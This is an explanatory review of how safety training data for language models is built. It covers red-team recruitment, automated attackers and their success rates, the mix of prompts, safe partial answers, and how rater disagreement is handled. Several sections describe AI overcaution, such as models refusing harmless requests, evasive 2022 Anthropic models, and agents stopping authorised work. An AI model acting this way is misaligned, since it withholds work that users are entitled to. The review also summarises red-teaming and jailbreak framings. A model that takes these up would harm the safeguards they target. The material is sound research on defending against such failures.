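Red-team data and user-flagged conversations would differ even if the red teamers had done their job perfectly, because users can flag any undesired behaviour, including useless code and unnecessary refusals, and someone who got help with a crime is unlikely to report it. Weidinger and colleagues add that the models' writing styles may have influenced the clusters. A developer could still use flagged conversations to find topics for red teamers, especially on advice, where a bad answer can hurt someone who meant no harm.

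The clusters also show how the instructions affected the data. STAR's most common subjects were gender stereotypes and racial bias, as its instructions intended. Anthropic and DEF CON gave looser instructions, but their dialogues also clustered around subjects such as malicious use and personal data. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that open-ended instructions do not produce broader coverage than structured ones. Their evidence is only suggestive, because the datasets also differ in date, participants and target model. A fair test would give the two kinds of instructions to similar people attacking the same model.

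### Domain experts

Experts can notice failures that crowdworkers would miss. OpenAI has brought in outside experts to test its major models since 2022, as Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) explain in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*. It chooses them based on the risks it expects. It gave priority to natural science, cybersecurity and signs of power-seeking for the language model GPT-4, and put more weight on misinformation and bias for the image generator DALL-E 3.

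OpenAI gives experts open-ended instructions when it wants to discover new risks, and specifies the subjects and the reporting format when it wants comparable results. Open-ended testing can reveal failures that a predefined list of subjects would leave out. For example, red teamers testing GPT-4o's speech feature found that the model sometimes produced unintended imitations of the user's voice.

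In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) ran a larger exercise on cultural bias with the non-profit Humane Intelligence. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes how partner institutes in nine Asian countries helped choose 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology. Before the exercise, the experts named the most important kinds of bias in their countries. India's experts added caste and South Korea's added physical appearance, both of which a general discrimination category can easily miss.

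The experts submitted 2,209 responses as failures, and trained annotators accepted 1,335 of them, or 60%. A later online round was open for twelve days and drew 308 participants, who submitted 3,104 responses. Annotators accepted 1,887 of those, or 61%. The experts' submissions were no more likely to be valid, but each expert found about 25 failures, compared with 6 per online participant. The format may explain part of that difference, since the experts worked together in scheduled sessions while online participants could log in whenever they liked.

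Participants scored higher for covering many kinds of bias, varying their prompts and causing failures with only one prompt. Of the experts' successful attempts, 86% took a single prompt. This partly reflects the scoring, which favoured short exchanges because they are easier to turn into automated tests. A developer who wanted to train a model for long conversations would need to score attempts differently.

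Prompts in regional languages accounted for 69% of the experts' successes and English prompts for 31%. IMDA notes that participants' fluency influenced this result. In a second round, more than 80 participants from 14 Asian countries tested whether AI applications leaked data, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026). GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* reports that the weaknesses were again more pronounced in regional languages.

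Expertise in red teaming is scarcer than expertise in medicine or law. *Organization Matters* (2025) interviewed 17 people working in or close to red teaming in China, and more than half had less than a year's experience. Red teamers' earlier training may also affect how they work. In interviews for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), practitioners with a background in reinforcement learning approached red teaming as exploration, while language-processing specialists compared it to sorting text into categories. A team from only one background might explore widely but label inconsistently, or the reverse.

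### Members of affected communities

In South Korea, many people look down on graduates of universities outside Seoul. For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), Kim, Lim and colleagues recruited students and graduates of these universities to look for that prejudice in chatbots. They advertised on two online forums and received 117 applications. They asked applicants to describe unpleasant experiences of the stereotype and excluded seven who showed symptoms of trauma, then selected 20.

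Participants received 20 minutes of training and optional prompt templates, then spent 45 minutes attacking a chatbot of their choice. They made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful, 16 unsuccessful and 14 ambiguous. Many adapted the templates to their own lives. One participant had heard, while working as a private tutor, that parents in some areas wanted only tutors from prestigious universities, and drew on this. An American crowdworker told only to find bias would be unlikely to think of this example.

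The study cannot show that these participants found more than outsiders would have, because Kim and colleagues recruited no outsiders for comparison. The participants also judged their own success. The method costs money, and the participants became more distressed during the task.

The table compares the three kinds of recruit. Its costs are rough, since the exercises paid for different amounts of work.

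| | Crowdworkers | Domain experts | Members of affected communities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best at finding | Common failures in large numbers | Failures that take specialist or local knowledge to recognise | Prejudice drawn from everyday life |
| Screening | Residence in one country, sometimes a demographic survey | Profession, or selection by an institution | Experience of the stereotype, signs of trauma |
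| Cost | At least $60,000 for 38,961 attacks, about $1.50 each | "Very resource-intensive", according to IMDA | $38 a person, or about $9 per attack |
| Main weakness | May be unable to judge technical answers | Few people, who may share a professional outlook | Small samples and greater personal distress |

A developer could ask experts and community members to define the harms and write the first examples, then pay a larger group to cover the remaining combinations. Experts would still have to judge the answers on dangerous technical subjects.

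### Automated attackers

A language model can also write attacks, often by learning from people's earlier ones. Ganguli and colleagues mention an early automated method that started from the conversations in Bot Adversarial Dialogues. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) concludes that automation saves time and money and works best when people supervise it.

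Automated attackers now often succeed more than people do. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compares the two on the same challenges and reports that automated attackers succeeded more often on most of them, especially those where systematic search helps. People sometimes did better when a challenge required a new idea.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) explains why comparisons between human and automated attackers can mislead. Open contests attract many beginners, so the average entrant does much worse than a skilled attacker. An automated system may also make thousands of attempts for every one a person makes, and a success rate per attempt doesn't account for the difference in cost.

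Attack methods designed by people and by language models can complement each other. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) tested a system with a library of attack methods against one of Meta's Llama models. The system succeeded 75% of the time with methods designed by people and 78% with methods proposed by a language model. With both, it succeeded 82% of the time according to the paper's table, or 86% according to its text. Adding the human-designed methods therefore raised the success rate by four to eight percentage points over the model-proposed methods alone.

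Automated attackers still depend on instructions that people write. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 190 of them automated, and found that the instructions varied greatly in length, detail and how they defined harm. To measure the effect of these differences, they took instructions from five exercises that had used human red teamers, including those of Ganguli and colleagues and Kim and colleagues. A language model rewrote each set to target one of three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the three levels were physical harm in general, loss of life, and instructions for making a particular poison.

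An automated attacker then used the 45 versions against five models, which gave 20,812 usable results. It succeeded 18.3% of the time with the least specific instructions, 16.1% with the intermediate ones and 17.3% with the most specific. More specific instructions lowered the success rate for physical harm, but the most specific ones produced the highest rate for psychological harm.

These results don't necessarily count against STAR's method, even though its instructions are fairly specific. Feffer and colleagues measured successful attacks, whereas STAR was designed to cover every combination. A low success rate for one combination may mean that the model is robust there, which is useful to know. Feffer and colleagues also used language models as attackers, and people might respond differently to the same wording.

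Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples (21.7% against 14.4%) and less often when they defined harm (15.1% against 18.7%). There were only five original sets of instructions, so other differences between them could explain these results. Feffer and colleagues also found that the kind of harm named in the instructions affected the odds of success almost as much as which model was attacked. They therefore want developers to publish, or at least describe, their instructions alongside any success rate.

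Automation also moves much of the judging to machines, which may be a greater weakness than the attacks. Feffer and colleagues used one language model to score every answer. That may work well for clearly dangerous instructions, but the automated judge in Pluralis missed most violations by the better-behaved models. A system that relied on such a judge could get a model to produce a subtle stereotype and then record the attack as a failure.

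People can write the first set of prompts and have a model produce variations on them, as OpenAI has done. Weidinger and colleagues suggest another way to divide the work, in which software explores the combinations of parameters and people choose the risks and settle borderline cases.

### From recorded failures to training data

Of the exercises with human red teamers, only Anthropic's led to a published test of models trained on the results. Weidinger and colleagues and Kim and colleagues recorded failures but did not train a model on them. IMDA plans to use its data for benchmarks. Ahmad and colleagues explain how OpenAI turns findings into automated tests and stronger safeguards, but they do not measure the effect of training on those findings. Feffer and colleagues did not train a model, and the success rates for *AutoRedTeamer* come from attacks on an existing model.

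Parameterised instructions, experts and community members therefore improve the data, but nobody has shown that these benefits carry over to the trained model. To test this for instructions, a researcher could collect the same number of dialogues with open-ended and with parameterised instructions, train a copy of a model on each set, and have new red teamers attack both. Dinan and colleagues' classifier became harder to fool after each round of attacks, which gives some reason for optimism. But it learned only to recognise offensive messages, which is simpler than learning how to answer them.

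The record's format also affects how easily a developer can train on it. Anthropic's interface produced pairs of answers ready for preference training, although both answers in a pair could be harmful. A STAR record is a dialogue with ratings and explanations, so someone would first have to write or generate a safer answer to pair with the harmful one.

The version of the model that red teamers test also matters. Ahmad and colleagues point out that testing an early version can inform the first rounds of post-training, but the failures found may no longer occur once the model improves. A developer can check by sending the old prompts to the current model and collecting its new answers before training on them.

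## Choosing the mix of prompts for safety training

The attacks that red teamers record make up only part of a safety training set. To limit over-refusal, developers also include requests that the model should answer.

### What a safety prompt set contains

A set usually combines four kinds of prompt, each with a target response for the model to learn. The examples here are invented.

| Kind of prompt | Example | Target response |
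|---|---|---|
| Plainly harmful | How can I poison my neighbour's dog without a vet noticing? | Refusal with a short reason |
| Borderline | How much rat poison is dangerous for a dog? | Warning signs and advice to call a vet at once, but no lethal dose |
| Harmless but similar to a harmful one | What's the best way to kill time at a dog show? | Full answer |
| Ordinary | How do I teach a dog to sit? | Full answer |

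Developers need to collect few extra ordinary requests, because these already fill most post-training datasets. Borderline prompts need the most care, because their labels are uncertain. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) took prompts from an existing safety dataset and kept those that their classifiers rated 35% to 65% likely to be harmful. Annotators wrote a sentence about what each user wanted, then judged whether the prompt was harmful. Their judgements matched the dataset's labels for only 72% of the 1,275 prompts. A developer who reused the original labels could train a model to refuse prompts it should answer, or the reverse.

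Safety classifiers that learned to state the user's intent before giving a label did clearly better than those that learned only the label.

### How the mix sets the refusal boundary

A model learns which features of a request go with a refusal. If the word "kill" appears only in prompts that the assistant refuses, the word alone predicts a refusal, and the model may refuse anyone who uses it. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the harmless example "How to kill a python process", a question about stopping a computer program. Including such prompts in the training data makes "kill" a poor predictor, so the model has to use the rest of the sentence.

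Mistaken refusals add up quickly because harmful requests are rare. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 requests are harmful, and a model refuses 99% of those and 2% of the rest:

- Correct refusals: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
- Mistaken refusals: 9,990 × 0.02 = 199.8
- Mistaken share of all refusals: 199.8 / 209.7 = 95%

About 200 of the model's roughly 210 refusals are of harmless requests. Over 100,000 requests, raising the refusal rate for harmful requests from 99% to 100% would prevent one harmful answer, while lowering the refusal rate for harmless requests from 2% to 1% would prevent about 1,000 mistaken refusals. Which improvement matters more depends on how severe the harm is. Allowing one rude joke is probably justified if it means 1,000 more useful answers, but allowing instructions for a nerve agent is not.

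### Evasive models at Anthropic in 2022

An early Anthropic project showed how the choice of target response can go wrong. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) began with about 44,000 comparisons from conversations in which crowdworkers asked for help and 42,000 from red teaming. Workers asking for help picked the better of two answers to continue the conversation, while red teamers picked the more harmful one, as they did in Ganguli and colleagues' data collection.

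The rejected answer could be harmful too, and the conversation had usually already gone wrong after the first turn. The data showed the model what to avoid, but not what a thoughtful reply to a harmful request looks like.

Many of the resulting models were evasive. Some recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues think a reply such as "I can't answer that" was probably enough to score very well on red-team prompts, and it is much easier to learn than giving good help. During training, the models' harmlessness scores rose to the top of the range found in the data, while their helpfulness scores still had room to improve.

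The researchers partly fixed this by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. They also recommended that workers choose the best answer in future, so that a model could learn to explain why a request is harmful and try to talk the user out of it. But in early trials, some workers got confused when they were asked to both provoke harmful answers and pick the least harmful one. A developer could avoid this by having one group of contributors attack the model and another choose or write the better reply.

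Anthropic's next project, *Constitutional AI* (2022), kept human feedback for helpfulness but used feedback from a model for harmlessness.

### How many safety examples a model needs

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues fine-tuned an early open model from Meta on 20,000 ordinary instructions and between 100 and 2,000 safety examples. They took the safety prompts from Anthropic's red-team data and used GPT-3.5 to write the answers, most of which were refusals.

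Without safety examples in the training data, 44 of the first 50 answers to malicious instructions were unsafe. Harmfulness scores started to fall with 100 safety examples and fell substantially with 500 to 1,000, about 2% to 5% of the data. Scores on tests of general ability hardly changed.

The researchers also tested the model on 50 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" When trained with 2,000 safety examples, about 9% of the data, the model responded overcautiously to more than half of these prompts.

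These percentages may not apply to other models. The main results come from a model with 7 billion parameters, and Bianchi and colleagues do not know whether larger models need more safety examples. The safety prompts also came entirely from red teaming, with no matching set of harmless prompts. The experiment therefore shows only that 2,000 safety examples are too many when most of them are refusals.

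The form of the prompts mattered as well as their number. Bianchi and colleagues trained some models on questions ("How do I break into a house?") and others on the same requests written as instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house"). Models trained on questions followed harmful instructions more often than models trained on instructions or on an even mix of the two. Even a model with no safety training tended to reject hateful claims when asked for its opinion, but it would argue for them when told to. Safety training that uses only one of these forms can leave a model prone to harmful responses to the others.

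### Matching harmless prompts to harmful ones

Later research suggests that a few hundred well-chosen harmless prompts can prevent more over-refusal than a much larger number of ordinary ones. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes a method that finds phrases in harmful training prompts that a model may learn to associate with refusal, then generates harmless prompts containing similar phrases. Models trained with about 22,000 ordinary instructions still refused many harmless requests, while models trained with 248 of the generated prompts had a much better balance between safety and over-refusal.

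A developer also needs variety among the matched prompts. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes FakeHarm, a training set with 18 types of these prompts, including figures of speech, violent verbs with harmless targets, professional contexts, historical questions and satire. A language model writes the prompts, and a filter keeps only those that the model in training answers properly. This ensures that each prompt has a usable target response, but it may also discard prompts that the model refuses every time, which are the ones it most needs to learn to answer.

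Agents can refuse too much mid-task. *AgentBoundary* (2026) labels each step of an agent's reasoning as safe and useful, unsafe, or safe but over-refusing. For example, an over-refusing agent might stop before changing a file even though the user has authorised the change. The training data leaves safe and useful steps unchanged and pairs each unsafe or over-refusing step with a minimally revised version, so a model trained to correct steps learns to fix over-refusing steps as well as unsafe ones.

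### Training for safe partial answers

For a borderline request, a full answer and a flat refusal can both be wrong. OpenAI trained its o3 model to choose between the two, and *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the result. When a prompt read like a technical exercise, o3 gave full electrical specifications for igniting a firework compound from a distance. It refused when another prompt asked for the same information but began "Tell me how to light".

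The researchers' alternative, called safe-completion, has three target responses. The model answers harmless requests in full. If a subject is restricted but not forbidden, it gives general guidance without operational details. If it can't safely help at all, it refuses, gives a brief reason and suggests something safer. Reinforcement learning then scores each answer from 0 to 1 on two measures and multiplies them:

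reward = helpfulness × safety

Suppose a full answer to a dangerous question scores 1 for helpfulness but 0.1 for safety, so its reward is 0.1. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, which gives the same reward. A refusal that offers useful alternatives might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. The reward is highest when the model helps as much as the policy allows.

Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their safety training, then tested them on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the rest. On malicious prompts, its safe answers scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. A bare refusal gets the lowest score by definition, so much of that gain probably came from adding explanations and alternatives to refusals.

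Human reviewers judged answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's more helpful in 30%. According to the automated grader, however, the safe-completion model was slightly less safe on malicious requests for help with illicit acts, although its unsafe answers tended to be less harmful.

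General guidance is not always safe, however. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) introduced 115 sets of matched prompts, in which the task stays the same but the user's intent is harmless, ambiguous or malicious. Across 20 models, high-level answers to the ambiguous prompts were often unsafe, because even an answer without steps can reveal a mechanism or a weak point. Answers that changed the request into a safer task and then helped with it in detail were much less likely to be unsafe. For example, if a user asks how burglars defeat a certain lock, even a general account of its weakness could help a burglar, so detailed advice on choosing a better lock would be safer and still useful to a householder.

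GPT-5.4 had the highest average score for safe helpfulness, at 0.56 out of 1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tied for second, but it also graded the answers, which may have affected the ranking. A perfect score was unrealistic because malicious prompts often leave little room for safe help.

Developers who train for partial answers also need to measure more than refusals. In *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of biology prompts, Claude Opus 4.7 refused every dual-use request. One group of models refused fewer than half but often gave partial answers. Only 32% of those partial answers showed any concern about safety, so many of the rest may have been incomplete for another reason. *ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes a more cautious approach, which steers the model towards more constructive refusals without changing which requests it refuses.

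### Prompts written by people and by models

People can draw on experience when they write prompts, but they are slow and expensive. A language model can write thousands of variations cheaply. Bai and colleagues showed a model about ten good prompts at a time and had it write more, which added 369,000 prompts to the 137,000 from their collected conversations. Reinforcement learning worked about equally well with either kind of prompt. That result concerns general training, so it doesn't show that a model can invent the rare or local kinds of harm that a person would know about.

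Generated prompts also need checking. The model that wrote prompts for Uppaal and colleagues often made the ambiguous ones too malicious or too innocent, so a second model classified them and sent the failures back. Human annotators then reviewed the finished sets.

Another common fault in generated prompts is too much explanation of why the user is asking. *SSP-Bench* (2026) instructs its generator to avoid phrases such as "for my thesis" and to write mostly short, direct questions of 8 to 15 words, as real users do. If every harmless training prompt about poison includes a good reason for asking, the model may learn to refuse people who give no reason and comply with anyone who invents one. Prompts written by people following generated instructions, as in STAR, avoid some of these faults but cost more.

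### Translated and native prompts

Machine translation is the quickest way to extend a prompt set to another language, and it produces matching prompts across languages. But the translated prompts keep the original writers' ideas of what people ask and what counts as harmful. In *AlbanianLLMSafety*, Zaghouani, Aldous and Fejzullaj (2026) argue that translated English prompts miss harms specific to the Albanian-speaking world. They had prompts written directly in Albanian, aiming for about 200 in each of 11 categories. The finished set has 2,951 prompts, with between 200 (for family abuse, among others) and 395 (for self-harm) in each category.

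The prompts average only 8.7 tokens and imitate what a vulnerable young person or someone with bad intentions might type. All are in Standard Albanian, so the set lacks the dialects and slang that people often use for insults and threats. It also has no target responses and no separate group of harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones. A developer would need to add both before training, because pairing all 2,951 prompts with refusals could cause the same problem Bianchi and colleagues found in English. Nobody has reported training a model on the set.

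*TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) measured the effect of local data, although on a classifier that blocks prompts rather than a model that answers them. The project fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 on prompts from a Taiwanese chatbot and a Taiwanese forum. On 665 test prompts, recall rose from 56% to 94%.

The original classifier had missed 58 unsafe prompts. About 69% of these used a local internet style that presents an insult or a demand as a gossipy question. In its strict setting, Qwen3Guard, a classifier trained on roughly 107,000 Mandarin prompts, wrongly flagged 21 safe prompts, 18 of them about politics. One was a request for a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine in the voice of Taiwan's president. Training on more Mandarin data had not stopped Qwen3Guard from flagging political discussion that people in Taiwan consider ordinary.

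Chu and colleagues also varied the proportion of unsafe prompts. The real data contained few of these, so a model with its safety training removed had rewritten some safe prompts as unsafe ones, and people had checked the results.

| Training set | Number of prompts | Safe prompts wrongly flagged | Unsafe prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% unsafe, as in real use | 16,267 | 0.2% | 94.0% |
| Half unsafe, some generated | 2,336 | 0.9% | 96.2% |
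| Half unsafe, none generated | 1,078 | 1.7% | 97.7% |

Chu and colleagues offer thin evidence for their conclusion that a realistic proportion of unsafe prompts reduces false alarms. The test had about 532 safe prompts, so the false-alarm rates for the three training sets amount to roughly one, five and nine mistakes. The set with the realistic proportion was also seven to fifteen times as large as the others, and its thousands of extra safe prompts alone could explain the difference.

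### Real conversations

Real conversations contain subjects and wording that paid writers may overlook, such as everyday advice, which Weidinger and colleagues found red teamers had rarely tested. But they are an inefficient source of harmful prompts. For TWGuard, automated tools flagged 930 of about 21,000 prompts sent to the chatbot as suspicious, and annotators found that only 48 of those were unsafe.

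The greater drawback is the loss of privacy. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reports from leaked documents that OpenAI is hiring hundreds of contractors to read ChatGPT conversations, including some in which users had asked ChatGPT not to share what they wrote. The contractors summarise what the user wants, then rate and criticise several possible answers. They don't see usernames, and software tries to remove personal details first, but OpenAI acknowledges that it can miss some. Contractors sometimes also see a summary of the user's earlier chats, which may mention where the person lives.

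The project aims to improve answers generally, including by making them less sycophantic. It is separate from OpenAI's reviews of users it detects planning to hurt someone, and contractors have to escalate any task that raises a safety concern. Cox therefore doesn't show that OpenAI turns these conversations into safety prompts. A developer that did so would face a worse version of the same privacy problem, because the most useful conversations would be about suicide, abuse and crime. It could instead use the conversations only to identify subjects and ways of asking, then pay contributors to write new prompts. Those prompts would be less realistic, but they would keep users' private disclosures out of the training set.

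### Repeated rounds of collection

After releasing a model, a developer can continue Dinan and colleagues' cycle of attack and repair by turning each failure that users or testers find into new training prompts. Bai and colleagues updated their models roughly weekly for five weeks and had workers talk to the new versions. With equal amounts of training data, workers preferred a model trained partly on the later conversations to one trained only on the earliest. But the weekly rounds produced 22,000 comparisons about helpfulness and none from red teaming, so they don't show that repeated rounds make a model safer.

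Developers can automate part of this work. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes FATE, a method that turns an agent's own failures into corrected training examples. It screens the corrections for security, usefulness and over-refusal, so that fixing one fault is less likely to create another.

The main risk is that the model learns to avoid only the failures already found. Suppose a user gets dangerous instructions by asking for them as a poem, and the developer adds fifty similar requests, paired with refusals, to the training set. The model may refuse those poems but still give the instructions as a song. It may also start refusing sad poems about death. Including harmless poems in the training set can prevent these unnecessary refusals, but the developer will discover that the model still answers dangerous requests in other forms only by testing forms the training set leaves out. For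 this reason, *AgentBoundary* set aside whole families of difficult test cases before generating any training data.

Prompts that exposed old failures are still useful as tests, because a later update can bring those failures back. But a perfect score on them is weak evidence that the model has no unknown failures, especially if the same prompts were in the training data. Later rounds of data collection can also become less varied, since reinforcement learning tends to narrow the range of answers a model gives. To counter this, Bai and colleagues had workers talk to several versions of the model during the same period.

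## Selecting raters and handling their disagreement

Once a developer has prompts and answers, raters have to judge which answers are harmful. They often disagree, even when they follow the same policy. The developer therefore has to choose the raters and decide how to handle conflicting labels, and both choices affect what the model learns.

### From ratings to training signal

Developers usually have several raters score each answer, combine the scores into one label, and use the labels to decide which answers the model should prefer. Suppose five raters read two answers to the same question. Two call answer A harmful and three call it harmless, while all five call answer B harmless.

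| Rule | Answer A | Answer B | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Harmless | Harmless | Nothing, because the answers tie |
| Average | 0.4 | 0 | To prefer B |
| Keep every rating | 2 harmful, 3 harmless | 5 harmless | To prefer B, from two raters' comparisons |
| Keep only unanimous items | Dropped | Harmless | Nothing |

Majority vote erases the two objections to answer A, and the average keeps them. The difference matters because preference training needs a better and a worse answer. Direct preference optimisation, for example, gives each answer a score:

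score = log(probability under the model in training / probability under the original model)

Training widens the gap between the preferred answer's score and the rejected one's. If two answers tie, there is no pair to train on.

An average can also hide a strong objection. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) gives the example of an angry Reddit comment that four men and four women rated from 1 (not offensive at all) to 5 (very offensive). The men's ratings were 2, 2, 3 and 3, and the women's were 1, 1, 3 and 5. Both groups averaged 2.5, even though one woman found the comment very offensive.

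### Training on different groups' ratings

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, tested how the choice of raters affects the trained model. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Each person read five answers and rated each one for toxicity, stereotypical bias, emotional awareness, sensitivity and helpfulness, which gave 27,375 ratings.

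The prompts were all about gender. A chatbot without safety training wrote the answers, sometimes instructed to answer as an empathetic person or as a believer in patriarchy. About three people rated each of the 1,761 answers, and they disagreed on 85% of them, counting any difference on a five-point scale, including one between "agree" and "strongly agree".

Men rated the answers "18% less toxic" than women did, meaning that the odds of a man choosing a more toxic rating were 0.82 times a woman's. If half of women called an answer toxic, roughly 45% of men would. Politics, ethnicity, age and country made no significant difference to toxicity ratings.

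Conservatives rated the answers more favourably than liberals on two other measures, with a difference of 27.9% for sensitivity and 27% for emotional awareness. Ali and colleagues' abstract gives the 27.9% figure for emotional awareness, but their detailed results show that it is for sensitivity. Black participants had 44% higher odds than White participants of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness, and 58% higher odds for sensitivity.

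The researchers then used direct preference optimisation to train seven open models, of 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, on one group's ratings at a time. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, scored their outputs. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 1, models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower than models trained on men's. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness by 0.049, and training on White participants' ratings instead of Black participants' raised it by 0.046.

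These effects are small, and the prompts may have made the gender difference larger than it would be elsewhere. Men and women might differ less about bomb-making instructions than about insults to women. Raters within each group also often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, ranged from 0.33 to 0.44 within the groups. A rater's group is therefore a poor predictor of how that person will rate a particular answer.

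The ethnic comparison used little data. The 138 Black participants could supply at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness, and the White group's training set was the same size. Occhipinti and colleagues found that other language models rate most like White, college-educated people. If GPT-4o-mini, the judge in this comparison, does too, it may have given higher marks to models trained on White participants' ratings for that reason. Two human experts checked only 50 of its scores and agreed with 85% of them.

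### Scales and rules for combining ratings

Ali and colleagues also trained the models on toxicity ratings combined in five ways. They do not report the size of each training set, so the last column is an estimate based on their description.

| Treatment of the ratings | Change in toxicity | Ratings or labels available |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all | −0.242 | 5,475 |
| Average, rounded to the nearest point on the scale | −0.229 | 1,761 |
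| Majority vote | −0.158 | 1,761 |
| One rater's label | −0.146 | 1,761 |
| Only unanimous items | −0.039 | About 260 |

Keeping all ratings reduced toxicity 53% more than majority vote did (a reduction of 0.242 against 0.158). The researchers conclude that disagreement contains useful information and that developers should preserve it. But keeping all ratings probably also gave the models about three times as many training examples.

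Averaging worked almost as well as keeping every rating, even though it leaves only one label per answer, as majority vote does. This suggests that the number of examples does not fully explain the results. It also suggests that developers may not need to preserve the disagreement itself, because a rounded average does not show whether the raters disagreed. The benefit may come from letting every rater's score influence the label.

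Majority vote was also at a disadvantage in this experiment because three people choosing from five options may all choose differently, and the researchers broke such ties at random. In those cases, majority vote amounts to picking one rater's label, which may be why those two rules gave similar results. Majority vote could do better with more raters or a yes-or-no question. The poor result for unanimous items may be mostly due to how few there were.

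The researchers compared rating scales in the same way. Five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, three-point ratings by 0.225 and binary ratings by 0.198, so the reduction was 22% larger with five-point ratings than with binary ones. However, raters used only the five-point scale, and the researchers merged its points to make the shorter scales. They also dropped neutral ratings from the binary version, which left it with fewer examples. The experiment shows that discarding detail makes the ratings less effective at reducing toxicity, but people given only two options might answer differently. Collecting five-point ratings is still the safer choice, because a developer can merge the points later but can't recover detail that wasn't collected.

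The training method mattered more than any of these choices about raters. When the researchers trained models on toxicity and emotional awareness together, direct preference optimisation reduced toxicity by 0.159, while a reinforcement learning method called GRPO reduced it by only 0.02 with the same data. Combining the two goals also made the reduction smaller, since training on toxicity alone had reduced it by 0.243.

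All seven models were "uncensored" versions that lacked the usual safety training. A commercial chatbot is much less toxic to begin with, so better ratings would probably reduce its toxicity by less.

### How many raters an item needs

With only a few raters, a label can depend on who happened to see the item. Suppose 40% of people would call a reply unsafe. If a developer picks five people at random, there is a 32% chance that most of them will call it unsafe. With 123 people, the chance is about 1%.

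*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes DICES, a dataset that Aroyo and colleagues published in 2023. DICES contains 350 conversations in which users tried to provoke a chatbot. For each conversation, 123 raters judged whether the chatbot's replies were safe. The dataset also records the raters' gender, age, education and ethnicity, and a reference label from safety experts for each conversation.

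Having everyone rate the same conversations lets developers compare groups directly, but it is expensive. The 43,050 ratings in DICES could have given 14,350 conversations three raters each. Estimates for small groups are still rough. If 25 of the raters belong to a group and 40% of them call a reply unsafe, the figure for the wider group could be about 19 percentage points higher or lower. A developer could have a large pool of raters label a small sample to find out which subjects divide people, then assign extra raters to those subjects in the main collection.

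A diverse pool of raters may not be representative of the population. Researchers who want to compare groups often recruit similar numbers from each, which overrepresents small groups. To estimate what the public thinks, they have to weight each group's ratings by its share of the population.

Suppose a minority group makes up 10% of the population, and 80% of its members call a joke harmful, compared with 30% of everyone else. Then 35% of the whole population (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3) calls the joke harmful. In a rater pool with equal numbers from the two groups, 55% would. A majority vote would therefore label the joke harmless if the developer recruited raters in proportion to the population, and harmful if the developer recruited equally from both groups.

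### Raters from the targeted group

Some developers give members of a targeted group more say about material that concerns them. In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects classifiers that detect toxic text. Their dataset has 6,822 machine-written posts about eight groups: Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQ+, Mexican and Muslim people, and women. Three members of the group and three outsiders rated each post.

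Members of the targeted group and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of posts. For most groups, outsiders more often called a post toxic when members did not, but for posts about Asian people, outsiders more often missed harm that members saw. In STAR, members also flagged more hate speech than outsiders did. Matching raters to the targeted group therefore changes the labels, but it doesn't reliably make them stricter or more lenient.

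The wording of the task may explain part of the contrast. Suvarna and colleagues asked whether a post would be toxic to the group it was about, so outsiders had to guess how other people would react. Cautious outsiders might assume that a post would hurt the group when it wouldn't.

Context affected the ratings too. For some posts, raters also saw a machine-written comment before the post and another after it. This context brought members' and outsiders' ratings closer together on posts about Asian and Black people, but further apart on posts about the other groups.

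The researchers then fine-tuned the same model on different raters' labels. They tested it on 669 posts, using the members' labels as the correct answers.

| Labels used in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 64.3% |
| Outsiders' | 72.3% |
| Majority vote of members and outsiders | 74.9% |
| Members' | 75.2% |

The gap between members' and pooled labels is only about two posts, while the gap between members' and outsiders' labels is about 19. However, the test favoured the members because it measured how well the model predicted their own judgement, so it does not show whose judgement the model ought to follow. A mixed pool with enough members gave nearly the same result as members alone, but it required six ratings per post instead of three.

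### What raters actually judge

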